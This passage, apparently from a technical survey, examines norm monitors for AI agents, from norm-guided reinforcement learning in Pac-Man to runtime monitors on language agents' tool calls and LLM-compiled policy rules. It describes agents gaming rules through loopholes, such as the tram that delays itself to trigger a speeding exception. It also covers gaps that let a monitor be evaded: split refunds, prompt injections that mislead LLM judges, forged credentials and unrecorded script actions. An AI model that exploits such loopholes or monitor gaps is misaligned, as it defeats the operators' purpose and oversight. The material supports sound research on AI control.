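In the earlier example of the car whose route crosses a forbidden private road, suppose, with invented figures, that the car loses one point per minute and γ is 1. The short route reaches the private road after 4 minutes and the destination 6 minutes later, while the public route takes 15 minutes. Training without the monitor gives the short route a value of −10 and the public route −15, so the car takes the short route. If the monitor then stops it at the private road, it has to drive 4 minutes back to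 the start and take the public route, for a total of 23 minutes.

If the monitor also blocks the private road during training, the best permitted action at the entrance is to turn back, which is worth −19. The value of the short route falls to −4 − 19 = −23, and the car takes the public route from the start.

However, the trained policy depends on the monitor and its rules. The car never drove onto the private road in training, so the Q-value for doing so is still at its starting value. If that was 0, it is higher than −19, so without the monitor, a car that arrived at the entrance for some other reason would drive in.

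The policy also adapts poorly if the owner opens the road to the public. Deleting the rule from the norm base doesn't change the −23, so the car keeps taking the longer route until somebody retrains it. A policy trained without the monitor would use the short route at once. Masking during training therefore somewhat limits the freedom to change rules without retraining.

### The monitor's verdict as a second objective

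Norm-guided reinforcement learning, the method in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead leaves the agent free to break the rules during training. The penalty for a forbidden action becomes a second reward, separate from the one for the task:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives O(¬a) in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent uses the usual update rule to learn two Q-values, Q_x for its task and Q_N for compliance. The paper tests two ways of combining them.

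- **Weighted:** take the action with the highest Q_x + w · Q_N, where w is a positive weight.
- **Ordered:** use strict lexicographic selection, with Q_N first and Q_x second.

The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. If each violation subtracts 10 points instead of 1, every Q_N is ten times as large, and the actions keep the same ranking. Designers who use the ordered rule therefore don't need to tune the penalty. Those who use the weighted rule still have to find a large enough w, so they tune the weight instead.

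The main test used the 5-by-3 maze with one ghost, where adding the monitor to an ordinary policy had cut its win rate sharply. Each agent trained on 9000 games and then played 1000. The weighted and ordered agents learned the same policy, so they share a row in the table.

| Training | Monitor during play | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
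| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The two rows with a monitor use the same maze, norm and monitor, but norm-guided training raised the win rate from 46.6% to 86.3%. The vegan norm therefore still allows frequent wins in this maze, and the reward-only policy lost so often because it had learned to rely on moves that the monitor removed. With the cautious norm base, we can't tell whether losses come from the norms themselves or from how the policy was trained.

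Removing the monitor after norm-guided training raises the number of ghosts eaten in 1000 games from 1 to 142, as the last two rows show. The one ghost eaten with the monitor in place was another case of Pac-Man and the ghost entering the power pellet's cell together. Removing the monitor also removes its running record of violations, and the Q-values alone don't show which norm an action broke or why.

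### Larger mazes

In the full maze, the agents estimated both Q-values from features. All versions won between 90% and 92% of their games. Over 1000 games, the reward-only policy ate 1,669 ghosts without the monitor and 43 with it, while the norm-guided policy ate 34 without it and 21 with it. The paper concludes that norm-guided training works better than the monitor alone, but the difference between 34 and 43 could easily be chance. The evidence for using both is stronger. The monitor blocks avoidable violations, and training can presumably teach the policy to stay out of corridors where two ghosts could trap it.

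These results are for the weighted rule only. Under the ordered rule, Pac-Man never left his starting position, where he could not break the norm.

*Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) extended norm-guided training to neural networks, using algorithms that optimize objectives in order of priority. In a miniature maze, the agents complied with the norms and won most of their games, but they performed worse in a more complex environment.

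### When the norms change or the monitor disagrees

The 2022 paper also tested adding a permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, the norm-guided agents then learned to play exactly like the reward-only agent, as they should, since the blue ghost was the only ghost there.

In the full maze, the norm-guided policy trained with the new permission ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game. One of its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours, so the policy couldn't learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. The reward-only policy with a monitor made full use of the permission, eating 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. After Neufeld split the feature by colour, the norm-guided policy ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but without a monitor it also ate 20 orange ones in 1000 games. A new rule may therefore require retraining and new features, which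 somebody has to work out by hand.

A norm-guided policy can also choose an action that the monitor used to train it would block. Neufeld gives the pacifist merchant, who must stay out of dangerous areas, a map with four of them. At one point the merchant can enter a dangerous area or go around it, but going around it forces him through two others later. The trained merchant enters, because one violation is better than two. A monitor that filters each move would block him, since a permitted move is available, and he would then commit both later violations. Combining the training with the monitor is therefore not always best, unless the monitor also looks ahead.

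### How an agent can trigger its own exception

A policy trained with the monitor's verdicts can learn where the exceptions are and how to bring them about. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for when an agent formally obeys a norm but gets around its purpose by exploiting a loophole. He noticed this while testing π-NoCCHIO, and the taxi that waited until evening so it could speed seems to be an example.

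One of his examples is a tram that must obey the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. Suppose it earns a point per passenger if it reaches the next stop on time. If it leaves on time, it carries 20 passengers and earns 20 points. If it waits three more minutes, it carries 30 and is late, so the exception applies. The tram speeds, makes up the time and earns 30 points.

A monitor that checks each action would report no violation, because no rule forbids waiting and a late tram is allowed to speed. Norm-guided training would not help either, because both plans have a Q_N of 0 and the policy would choose between them by reward.

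To define norm avoidance for reinforcement learning, Alcaraz separates non-compliance from violation. An action is non-compliant if the norm would forbid it in the absence of any exception. It is a violation only if no exception applies. The late tram's speeding is therefore non-compliant without being a violation. Such an action counts as norm avoidance unless it meets these conditions:

1. Something outside the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no compliant path to its goal.
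2. The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path there would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition excuses an action only if both conditions hold. Alcaraz applies it more leniently. In one test case, he accepts a car driving on the pavement to get past an obstacle, although only the first condition holds. The tram meets neither condition, because it made itself late and could have reached the next stop by leaving on time.

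### When getting around a norm is legitimate

The car that plans a route around the private road also escapes a prohibition, but it does what the owner wanted, which was for cars to stay off the road. Alcaraz's definition doesn't cover this case, because the car does nothing non-compliant. The tram, by contrast, ends up speeding along the street, which the limit was meant to prevent.

Motives can also matter. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. Alcaraz points out that people can lie about their reasons, and that a law against such adoptions would also stop genuine dog lovers from adopting. He holds artificial agents to a stricter standard because they have no rights that such a restriction could infringe.

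His definition covers only exceptions, but an agent can also escape a duty by preventing its condition from arising. For example, a robot that must warn people about any broken glass it detects could stop looking at the floor. This would defeat the purpose of the duty, but the definition would not apply because the robot would never do anything non-compliant.

### Three ways to discourage norm avoidance

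Alcaraz's mitigations change how the agent chooses actions. The agent learns an additional value, Q_D, which estimates whether an exception will cancel the norm. It is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if it won't. The agent is responsible for the exception if another available action had a higher Q_D than the one it took. At the tram stop, leaving has a Q_D of 0 and waiting has −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for being late. If a jammed door has already made the tram late, every action has a Q_D of −1, and the tram is not responsible.

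The simplest method, Lex, compares actions by three criteria in strict order.

| Plan | Violations | Non-compliance after the agent's own exception | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, then speed | 0 | −1 | 30 |

The plans tie on violations, but leaving on time wins on the second criterion, so the agent never compares the rewards. After the jammed door, speeding would score 0 on the second criterion, and the tram could make up the time.

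Before considering reward, Lex-C also prefers plans that reach more of the agent's goals, and then plans with less non-compliance of any kind. Lex-O makes the same comparisons but excuses an agent that triggered the exception on the best path to another goal. This excuse applies only if the path required no violation and no non-compliance after an exception the agent itself triggered.

In six small deterministic environments, Alcaraz compared these methods with a policy that maximizes reward. If a method rated two paths equally good, he recorded the worse one. In the energy cases, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool.

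| Case | Behaviour counted as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no other route | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road blocked, another route exists | Take the other route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent could draw less energy in order to buy more | Draw the optimal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent draws less because it shares with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
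| Tram could wait in order to speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram waits to serve a busy stop | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails when the road is blocked but another route exists. The car did not cause the obstacle, so Lex doesn't count driving on the pavement against the car. Lex-C corrects this by adding a criterion for non-compliance.

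Lex-C and Lex-O differ only when the agent shares energy with its neighbours. Under Lex-C the agent shares but doesn't buy from the grid, while under Lex-O it does both. Alcaraz thinks doing both is correct, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. Under Lex-O, an agent that shares energy only so that it can buy from the grid would be excused, as long as the designers had listed sharing as a goal. The list of goals therefore determines which reasons count as legitimate, and designers have to write it with that in mind.

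The methods produce the intended choices in these six test cases, but Alcaraz built the cases from the same distinctions as his definition. The tests don't show how well the methods would work when outcomes depend on chance or estimates are inaccurate. The criterion for responsibility is strict, so if waiting made the tram even slightly more likely to be late, the tram would be responsible for the exception. Alcaraz suggests allowing a tolerance, but this would also excuse small steps towards an exception. His methods don't cover agents that work together, such as two trams that each delay the other so that both are allowed to speed.

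## Monitors around the tool calls of language agents

An agent playing Pac-Man chooses from at most five moves, but a language agent can vary the arguments of each tool call. If a refund tool accepts any amount up to $10,000, to the cent, each order has a million possible refunds. An email tool with a free-text body allows a practically unlimited number of messages. Most monitors for language agents therefore check one proposed call at a time and, after blocking a call, usually let the model propose another.

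A language agent's current state also contains less of the information that the rules need. In Pac-Man, the positions in the maze and the state of the ghosts were enough to check the vegan norm. Whether a language agent may pay a refund can depend on an approval that somebody gave forty calls earlier. Many language agents face a further risk that the Pac-Man agent did not, because they read text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them.

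### Following one refund through a monitor

A tool call is more regular than the text around it. It has a name and named arguments, such as refund(order: 118, amount: 50), and developers declare the type of each argument. Xiao and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Developers can therefore keep the same rules for tool calls when they switch to another model. The agent can still do harm with words alone, for example by telling one customer another customer's address. Rules can also match patterns in the agent's messages, but a text pattern is much cruder than a typed argument.

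Xiao and colleagues' monitor, ContrAgent, comes with a worked refund rule. An approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. With U for "until" and G for "always", we can write this as:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

After each action, the monitor keeps only the part of the formula that still has to hold. An invented session might go like this.

| Proposed action | Verdict | What remains of the rule |
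|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Pass | Both parts |
| Refund $30 | Block, no approval yet | Both parts |
| Obtain approval | Pass | The $42 limit |
| Refund $50 | Block, over the limit | The $42 limit |
| Refund $40 | Pass | The $42 limit |

When the agent proposes the $50 refund, the monitor first turns the call into truth values, with "refund" true and "amount ≤ 42" false. These values make the remaining formula false, so no later action could make the trace comply. The monitor rejects the call before the tool runs and removes it from the trace. It then sends the model a message with the rule's identifier, a short reason and any required next step. Rule writers can also have the monitor redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human.

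Removing the rejected call from the trace matters when a rule counts calls. The $42 limit applies to each call separately, so the agent could pay out $50 as $42 and then $8. A second rule allowing one refund per session would prevent this, but if the rejected $50 refund stayed in the trace, that rule would also block the permitted $40 refund.

The formula's "until" requires an approval to happen at some point, which the English version does not make clear, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours ends in a violation. A weaker "until", which also holds if no refund ever occurs, would avoid this.

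### Rules for one call at a time

Many rules don't need the trace. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response to enforce. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. This Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other Bobs, so the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is family:

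```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies just before a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", and all of a rule's conditions must hold. Here the monitor pauses the agent and shows the transfer to the user, who allows or stops it.

The rule is short because most of the logic is in is_to_family_member, a Python function that a developer or a language model has to write. If the function compares only first names, a new colleague called Bob counts as family and the agent sends the money without asking. The error would be in the label rather than the rule, as with the misplaced ghost.

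When an action violates a rule, the monitor can ask the user, stop the agent, run an action that the developers prepared, or tell the model about the violation and let it choose a corrective action. With the last response, the outcome depends on the model again, so the corrective action needs the same check as the original one.

Wang and colleagues built their monitor into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The monitor can intervene before an action, after the agent receives a result, and when the agent declares the task finished. The rule language has no operators for "before" or "until", but its condition functions can read the trace. A programmer could therefore check for an earlier approval, though each such check needs its own code. The monitor allows any call that no rule covers.

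Progent follows the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deterministic control of tool calls outside the language model, with policies written in a language based on JSON, a common data format. For a hypothetical bookkeeping agent, a policy might permit payments to three named suppliers, up to $500 each. Developers list what the task needs instead of everything that could go wrong, so forgetting a supplier leads to a false block, whereas forgetting a danger when using AgentSpec leads to a missed violation.

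### Rules over the trace

Checking an amount or a recipient does not establish that the customer is who she claims to be. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take a case from a benchmark in which a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In their system, Agent-C, the agent may call get_order_details only if an earlier call looked up the customer by email and three conditions hold:

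- The lookup found a user.
- That user owns the order in question.
- The order exists.

Without the second condition, a customer could identify herself truthfully and then read someone else's order. The earlier calls may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C queries the shop's database.

To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the rules into logic, and passes both to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements about numbers, text and other data can all be true together. The check runs while the model is still generating the call. With an open model, Agent-C can back up and have the model rewrite a single argument, with a penalty on the rejected version. Commercial providers don't reveal all the token probabilities this requires, so for closed models Kamath and colleagues use a coarser version in which the model generates the call again. Both versions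 stop after a set number of attempts.

A second rule limits where refunds can go. The shop's policy allows the original payment method or an existing gift card. If a customer paid by credit card and wants the refund sent to PayPal, Agent-C finds the mismatch in the database and rejects the call. The published rule is weaker than the policy for gift cards, because it only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not that the card belongs to the customer. The money could therefore go to a stranger's card unless the refund tool checks ownership itself.

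Sometimes a rule has to follow one particular item from call to call. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent first estimates the camera's own motion, M, then uses M to pick out other moving objects. The rule is that nothing may use such an estimate until a separate step has validated it:

precedence(use x, validate x)

The two occurrences of x must refer to the same item. In the recorded run, the agent validated its final output but not M. A rule that required only some validation before the hand-off would have accepted this run.

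VIGIL, the monitor of Li and colleagues, first converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a limited record of the output. A file read through a shell command and one through a dedicated tool become the same kind of event. For the dashcam run, the events establish these facts:

1. Step 3 produced M.
2. Step 5 is about to use M.
3. No step before step 5 validated M.

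The rule requires that if step 5 uses M, some earlier step validated M. VIGIL uses a solver to check whether this requirement is consistent with the facts. It isn't, so the call would break the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of requirements that contradicts the facts. Here that set contains only the requirement on step 5, so VIGIL blocks the call at that step and identifies it in its report.

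VIGIL runs one such query for each statement in the policy. Since the facts are already fixed, the solver has little to search for and is probably useful mainly for identifying the offending call. Precedence is one of six forms a statement can take. Others ban an action outright, require a response within a certain number of steps, or forbid an action until something else has happened.

The third fact in the dashcam case is that M was not validated. VIGIL treats any event missing from its record as one that did not happen, so if a script had validated M without a recorded call, VIGIL would wrongly block step 5. Under a ban on deleting files, VIGIL would instead miss a violation if a script deleted a file without a recorded call.

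ContrAgent's rules are called contracts because each one pairs a guarantee by the agent with an assumption about its environment. For refunds, the contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data. If the service breaks down, the monitor reports a failed assumption, so the operator knows to check the service rather than the agent. The monitor can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

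A contract can also require a particular call immediately after a trigger. The monitor tells the model which call to make and rejects any other call, but the agent can still end the session without making the required one.

### Checking the plan before the first call

An agent can still get stuck even if each of its tool calls follows the rules, as Pac-Man did in the dead-end alley. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight in order to rebook it, and the monitor then blocks the new booking. Every call that took effect was permitted, but the customer has no flight. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by verifying the whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

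One of their examples is a request to cancel reservation RES123. The airline's policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. The model proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

The model's plan omits the check on flown flights. The model must write its plan in a small formal language, so Soteria can pass it to Dafny, a program that verifies other programs. Dafny analyzes every branch and finds one that cancels without the check. The model gets this diagnosis and revises the plan.

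Besides compliance with the policy, Soteria verifies that every tool call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan can't get stuck. If step 3 had one branch for "less than 24" and another for "more than 24", neither would cover exactly 24 hours, and the plan would fail. Soteria also keeps verified sub-plans for common procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund. The model can combine these, so it has less to write.

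Soteria needs a contract for each tool, stating what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards, but unlike a shield it doesn't need a model of everything the environment might do. If a tool returns something its contract rules out, Soteria's proof about the plan may no longer hold, so it aborts the run.

A model can deviate from a verified plan while carrying it out. Soteria shows the model the remaining steps and removes branches as results come in. For example, if the customer booked 26 hours ago, it removes the option to cancel. The model can still propose to cancel, so a runtime monitor checks every call against the trace and the policy. When the monitor blocks a call, the model can continue with one of the remaining steps. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan.

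If the model fails to produce a fully verified plan within the allowed number of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and adds the unproved rules to the model's prompt as warnings. The runtime monitor still blocks forbidden calls.

### Permissions that create duties

The monitors above mostly decide whether a call may go ahead. Joshi and colleagues argue that organizations also need rules about what must happen after they permit a call. Their system, AgenticRei, uses a deontic policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (which release an agent from an obligation).

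AgenticRei reduces each call to a triple of subject, action and resource. An attempt by a reporting agent to export customer records might become (reporting agent, export, customer records). One of the published policies covers such exports:

- No agent may export a regulated dataset.
- An agent with a credential from the company's compliance authority may export one.
- The permission outranks the prohibition.
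- Any action without an explicit permission is denied.

Before evaluating the triple, the monitor discards credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust. If the reporting agent has no valid credential, the prohibition applies and the export does not run. If it has one, the permission overrides the prohibition. The monitor also denies the action if the rules don't cover it, or if the engine crashes or times out.

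The third rule works like the hospital's r3 > r1. In the policy language Cedar, by contrast, prohibitions always override permissions, as in the ethical governor, so the company would have to write the credential into the prohibition as an exception. A priority in AgenticRei is also a named entry in the norm base, so the company can make rules about who may change it.

Constitutive norms take the form of a hierarchy of classes. If a hospital bans agents from reading protected health information and declares treatment plans to be a kind of protected health information, the ban covers treatment plans. If the hospital later adds genetic test results under the same class, the ban covers those too, without anyone editing the ban.

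A permission can come with a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. When AgenticRei permits the installation, it records the duty with a deadline and adds a reminder to the tool's result. If the deadline passes without a notification, AgenticRei raises an alarm. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot make the agent fulfill this duty, just as it could not enforce the earlier duty to report access to file X.

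Joshi and colleagues combine these devices in a policy for a payments agent. The agent needs the treasury's approval for high-value payments. Payments above a legal threshold create a duty to file a report within 15 days, and a dispensation waives this duty if the recipient belongs to an exempt class.

Taken on its own, the published code does something different. Its only permission to pay requires treasury approval, so default denial would block even a $20 payment that lacked approval. The duty to report is attached to that permission regardless of the amount, so even a small approved payment would require a report. Neither mistake lets a forbidden payment through, but both would annoy the agent's users, who might then ask for looser rules.

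AgenticRei is a prototype that Joshi and colleagues demonstrate through examples like these. It checks a credential's issuer against a trusted list but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential would presumably pass. The connection to production agent frameworks is unfinished. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent communicating with the policy engine.

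### Guards that rely on a language model

Symbolic rules need labels, and some norms don't have convenient labels. For example, no typed argument shows whether an email is threatening or whether a summary leaves out an important risk. A second language model can act as a guard by reading the email and judging it against a policy in plain English. He et al. describe such guards as easy to deploy but probabilistic, with no formal guarantee.

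The judge's verdicts can vary, so an operator who reruns the check on a blocked payment may get a different answer. The judge may also have to read text that an attacker wrote, and the injection that misled the agent could then mislead the judge too. Injected instructions don't affect a solver that compares 50 with 42, although an attacker can still try to corrupt the data it receives.

Wang and colleagues describe GuardAgent as enforcing safety policies through automatically generated guardrails, which developers still have to implement separately for each agent. Generated code can be deterministic, but if a model writes new code for each request, two similar requests may be checked differently.

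ShieldAgent combines symbolic rules with probabilities. According to Joshi and colleagues, it extracts rules from policy documents, expresses them in temporal logic and organizes them into circuits. It then uses the circuits to calculate the probability that the agent's actions comply. Several weak signs of a violation can therefore add up, even if none would break a strict rule. The designers also have to choose a threshold, with the same trade-off between missed violations and false blocks as for a robot's sensors.

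Language models help write the rules for several of the symbolic monitors, so the two approaches partly overlap. In Soteria, people check the rules before use. In VIGIL's published algorithm, a language model drafts the policy using the actions and arguments that appear in the run, and a program checks that each statement fits those terms. VIGIL's verdict is deterministic once the policy is fixed, but a second draft from the same specification could lead to a different verdict.

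### What security agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns against checking an agent's permissions only once. Agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the guidance, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects another firm's scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants the component broad access at startup. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on the permissions from startup, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check for each request. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorization continuously at runtime, with a central policy decision point for each request. They also recommend that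 agents stop and escalate to a human in uncertain situations.

Joshi and colleagues cite the guidance in support of their approach. The guidance does support checking every call outside the agent, but its advice on per-request checks concerns identity and access. The agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override, but they do not specify a rule language, require rules over the trace, or choose between symbolic rules and language models. They advise several layers of protection, including a second agent that validates new tasks against policy.

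Another of their scenarios shows that checking every call is not enough if the check covers only the agent's own permissions. A company gives an update agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install patches. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and a fresh check of its permissions would have allowed this, because it has the right to delete files. To catch this, the monitor would have to check who made the request, or hold every log deletion until a human approves it, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend.

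## Writing the rules and checking that they say what was meant

A monitor enforces whatever rules people give it, so one error in translating a policy can affect every decision the rule covers. Suppose an airline gives its refund agent this policy: "Refund only unused tickets unless the airline cancelled." In the normative supervisor's notation, a first attempt might be:

- r1: used ⇒O ¬refund
- r2: airline_cancelled ⇝O refund

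The first rule forbids refunding a used ticket, and the second lifts the ban if the airline cancelled the flight. The rule writer still has to make at least six choices that the sentence doesn't settle.

| Choice | One reading | Another reading | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a refund? | Money only | Money or vouchers | The agent offers a voucher for a used ticket |
| What is unused? | No flight taken | This flight not taken | A passenger flies out, then skips the return |
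| How far does the exception reach? | The whole ticket | The cancelled flight only | A passenger flies out, then the airline cancels the return |
| Is the exception a permission or a duty? | The agent may refund | The agent must refund | The agent turns down a passenger after a cancellation |
| When must the cancellation hold? | At any time before the refund | At the moment of the refund | The airline cancels a flight, then reinstates it |
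| Who decides that it happened? | The airline's records | The passenger | A passenger reports a cancellation that the records lack |

As written, r1 and r2 would let the agent refund the full price to a passenger who had already taken the outbound flight, if the airline then cancelled the return flight.

The form of a rule also matters when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses two forms. One blocks a call while a condition holds, and the other blocks it until a condition holds. If the booking system doesn't report whether a passenger used the ticket, "block the refund while the ticket is used" lets the refund through, but "block the refund until the ticket is unused" stops it.

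Yu and colleagues worked with the policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It's unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. Without a monitor, 66.3% of an agent's state-changing calls broke the rules if every change needed its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" could cover several. Their hand-written checker doesn't test whether the agent listed the details first, because they had no way to check this mechanically.

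*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives a similar example from a car assistant. When the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must "close all windows if they are open more than 20%". The compiled rule checks each window separately. If the driver's window is 50% open and the passenger's is 10% open, the assistant closes only the driver's, although "all windows" could also mean both.

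### Compiling policy text with a language model

People who write rules by hand can ask the policy's owner about such cases, but they also miss some. Yu and colleagues wrote reference rules for the airline and for an online shop, then checked the rules' verdicts on 160 calls against a language model's. The verdicts differed on 77 calls. The transcripts showed that the model was wrong about the facts in 30 of these, and another 43 were matters of interpretation. Three were real gaps in the shop's rules, which had missed, for example, a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow. Yu and colleagues added two rules to close the gaps.

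The NOMOS compiler has a language model propose rules for each clause, using a list of conditions that people prepared. It repeats this five times and keeps the rules that most runs produce. A program also checks whether each rule can work. These steps left 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of the 53 for the shop.

The program found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a ban on using any tool before authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

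The finished rules blocked 97.4% of the airline calls that the hand-written rules blocked, but only 80.5% of the shop calls. Some of the gap came from clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. Yu and colleagues also cite results for rules that a language model wrote in AgentSpec's language. For embodied agents, these rules had about 96% precision and 71% recall, so few of their alarms were false, but they missed more than a quarter of the cases they should have caught.

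A rule can be correctly formatted and still be wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model translated 714 sentences into access rules. The Policy Machine, a reference program from the US standards institute NIST, accepted every translation, but only about 44% exactly matched the reference answers. Forcing the model to follow a formal grammar made almost no difference. Exact match is a strict measure, so some of the other translations may have been close.

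The Policy Machine cannot check conditions, so one way of exporting the rules made 98 of 715 permissions unconditional. For example, a nurse permitted to read records only during a shift could then read them at any time. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns of similar losses when a compact rule language cannot express time limits, and concludes that high-stakes rules still need human oversight.

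### How much compiled rules vary

Compiling the same text twice can produce different rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) acknowledges this for its own compiler, even though the compiler checks and tests its output. When Yu and colleagues recompiled the text for their test of the checks, they got 8 rules instead of 10 from the airline's policy and 4 instead of 5 from the shop's.

The difference can affect security. Yu and colleagues compiled a travel policy twice and got different rules for creating calendar events. One version checked whether the user had named the event's title. The other checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and it let through an event, requested by an attacker in a prompt injection, that the first would have blocked.

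Developers can keep the rules from varying during use by compiling the policy once, reviewing the result and storing it. The in-car system instead compiles its policy at the start of each conversation, so two drivers could presumably get different rules from the same text.

### Learning rules from failures

An agent's own mistakes can also supply rules. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, use ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. In some tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the game at once. A language model reads records of failed and successful runs, then fills in one of six rule templates, such as "do A before B". A program replays the proposed rule on the records and accepts it if it meets three conditions:

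- It blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful runs and in failed runs with a high enough score.
- It blocks at most 10% of actions in the successful runs alone.

The successful runs are essential. In an early test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model saw only failures, and its rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs. On ScienceWorld runs set aside for testing, rules that had passed the replay test had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for rules that had failed it.

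Zhao and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure three times on the same evidence to measure variation. Only 2 of 20 task types got the same combination of templates every time, and 12 got the same verdict from the replay test. The rules were more similar in their decisions than in their templates, agreeing on 86.1% of 1,102 decisions, though agreement was only 49.2% for one task type.

The learned rules made the same decisions as hand-written rules on all 1,307 WebShop actions in the test. For the ordering rule in ScienceWorld, they never blocked an action that the hand-written rules allowed, but they allowed about 19% of the actions that the hand-written rules blocked. Zhao and colleagues also report that the share of ScienceWorld runs with a violation fell from 70% to 0%, but they counted violations with the learned rule itself. The drop shows that the monitor enforced that rule,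 but a wrong rule could have produced the same result.

This method can only find rules whose violation makes the agent fail. In Yu and colleagues' shop tests without a monitor, 52 of the 239 runs that the benchmark scored as successful broke a reference rule, mostly by making a second change after a single "yes". A system that learned from these scores would treat those runs as good behaviour.

### Inducing rules from past decisions

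If an organization has records of its decisions, a program can look for rules that reproduce them. Alcaraz does this with ARIA, an algorithm that builds a graph of arguments like those in his π-NoCCHIO system. It starts with the decision alone and adds one attack at a time, searching for the graph with the fewest errors. If two graphs make equally many errors, it chooses the one with fewer attacks. From past refund decisions, it might learn that "used" attacks "refund" and that "airline cancelled" attacks "used", which would recover both the ban and its exception.

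Alcaraz tested ARIA on six datasets, training on 70% of the cases and testing on the rest. Over ten runs, its accuracy averaged 91.5%, ranging from 79.3% on heart disease to 95.7% on votes in the US Congress. The other four datasets cover flowers, wine and two more medical diagnoses. All six test whether ARIA can reproduce classifications, but none contains norms with known exceptions.

His example from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, is closer to the problem. Two versions of the algorithm produced different graphs, each 98.4% accurate on the same test cases. In one graph, nothing can outweigh the fact that a group was crossing legally, while in the other the number of children can matter too. Because the graphs are equally accurate, somebody has to decide whether children should count. The labels also record what people chose, which may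 not be what they should have chosen.

Rules can also be hard to infer from records of behaviour. Alcaraz notes that methods based on observation struggle to find prohibitions when everybody complies. If no agent has ever refunded a used ticket, the records may not show whether a rule forbids such refunds or nobody has asked for one.

### What the checks can find

A consistency proof can show that no two rules ever contradict each other, and related analyses can find rules that never apply. If the airline adds a strict ban on refunding used tickets and a strict duty to refund every cancelled flight, a prover can find that the two rules conflict for a used ticket on a cancelled flight. But the prover would accept the rule "refund only used tickets" because it is consistent.

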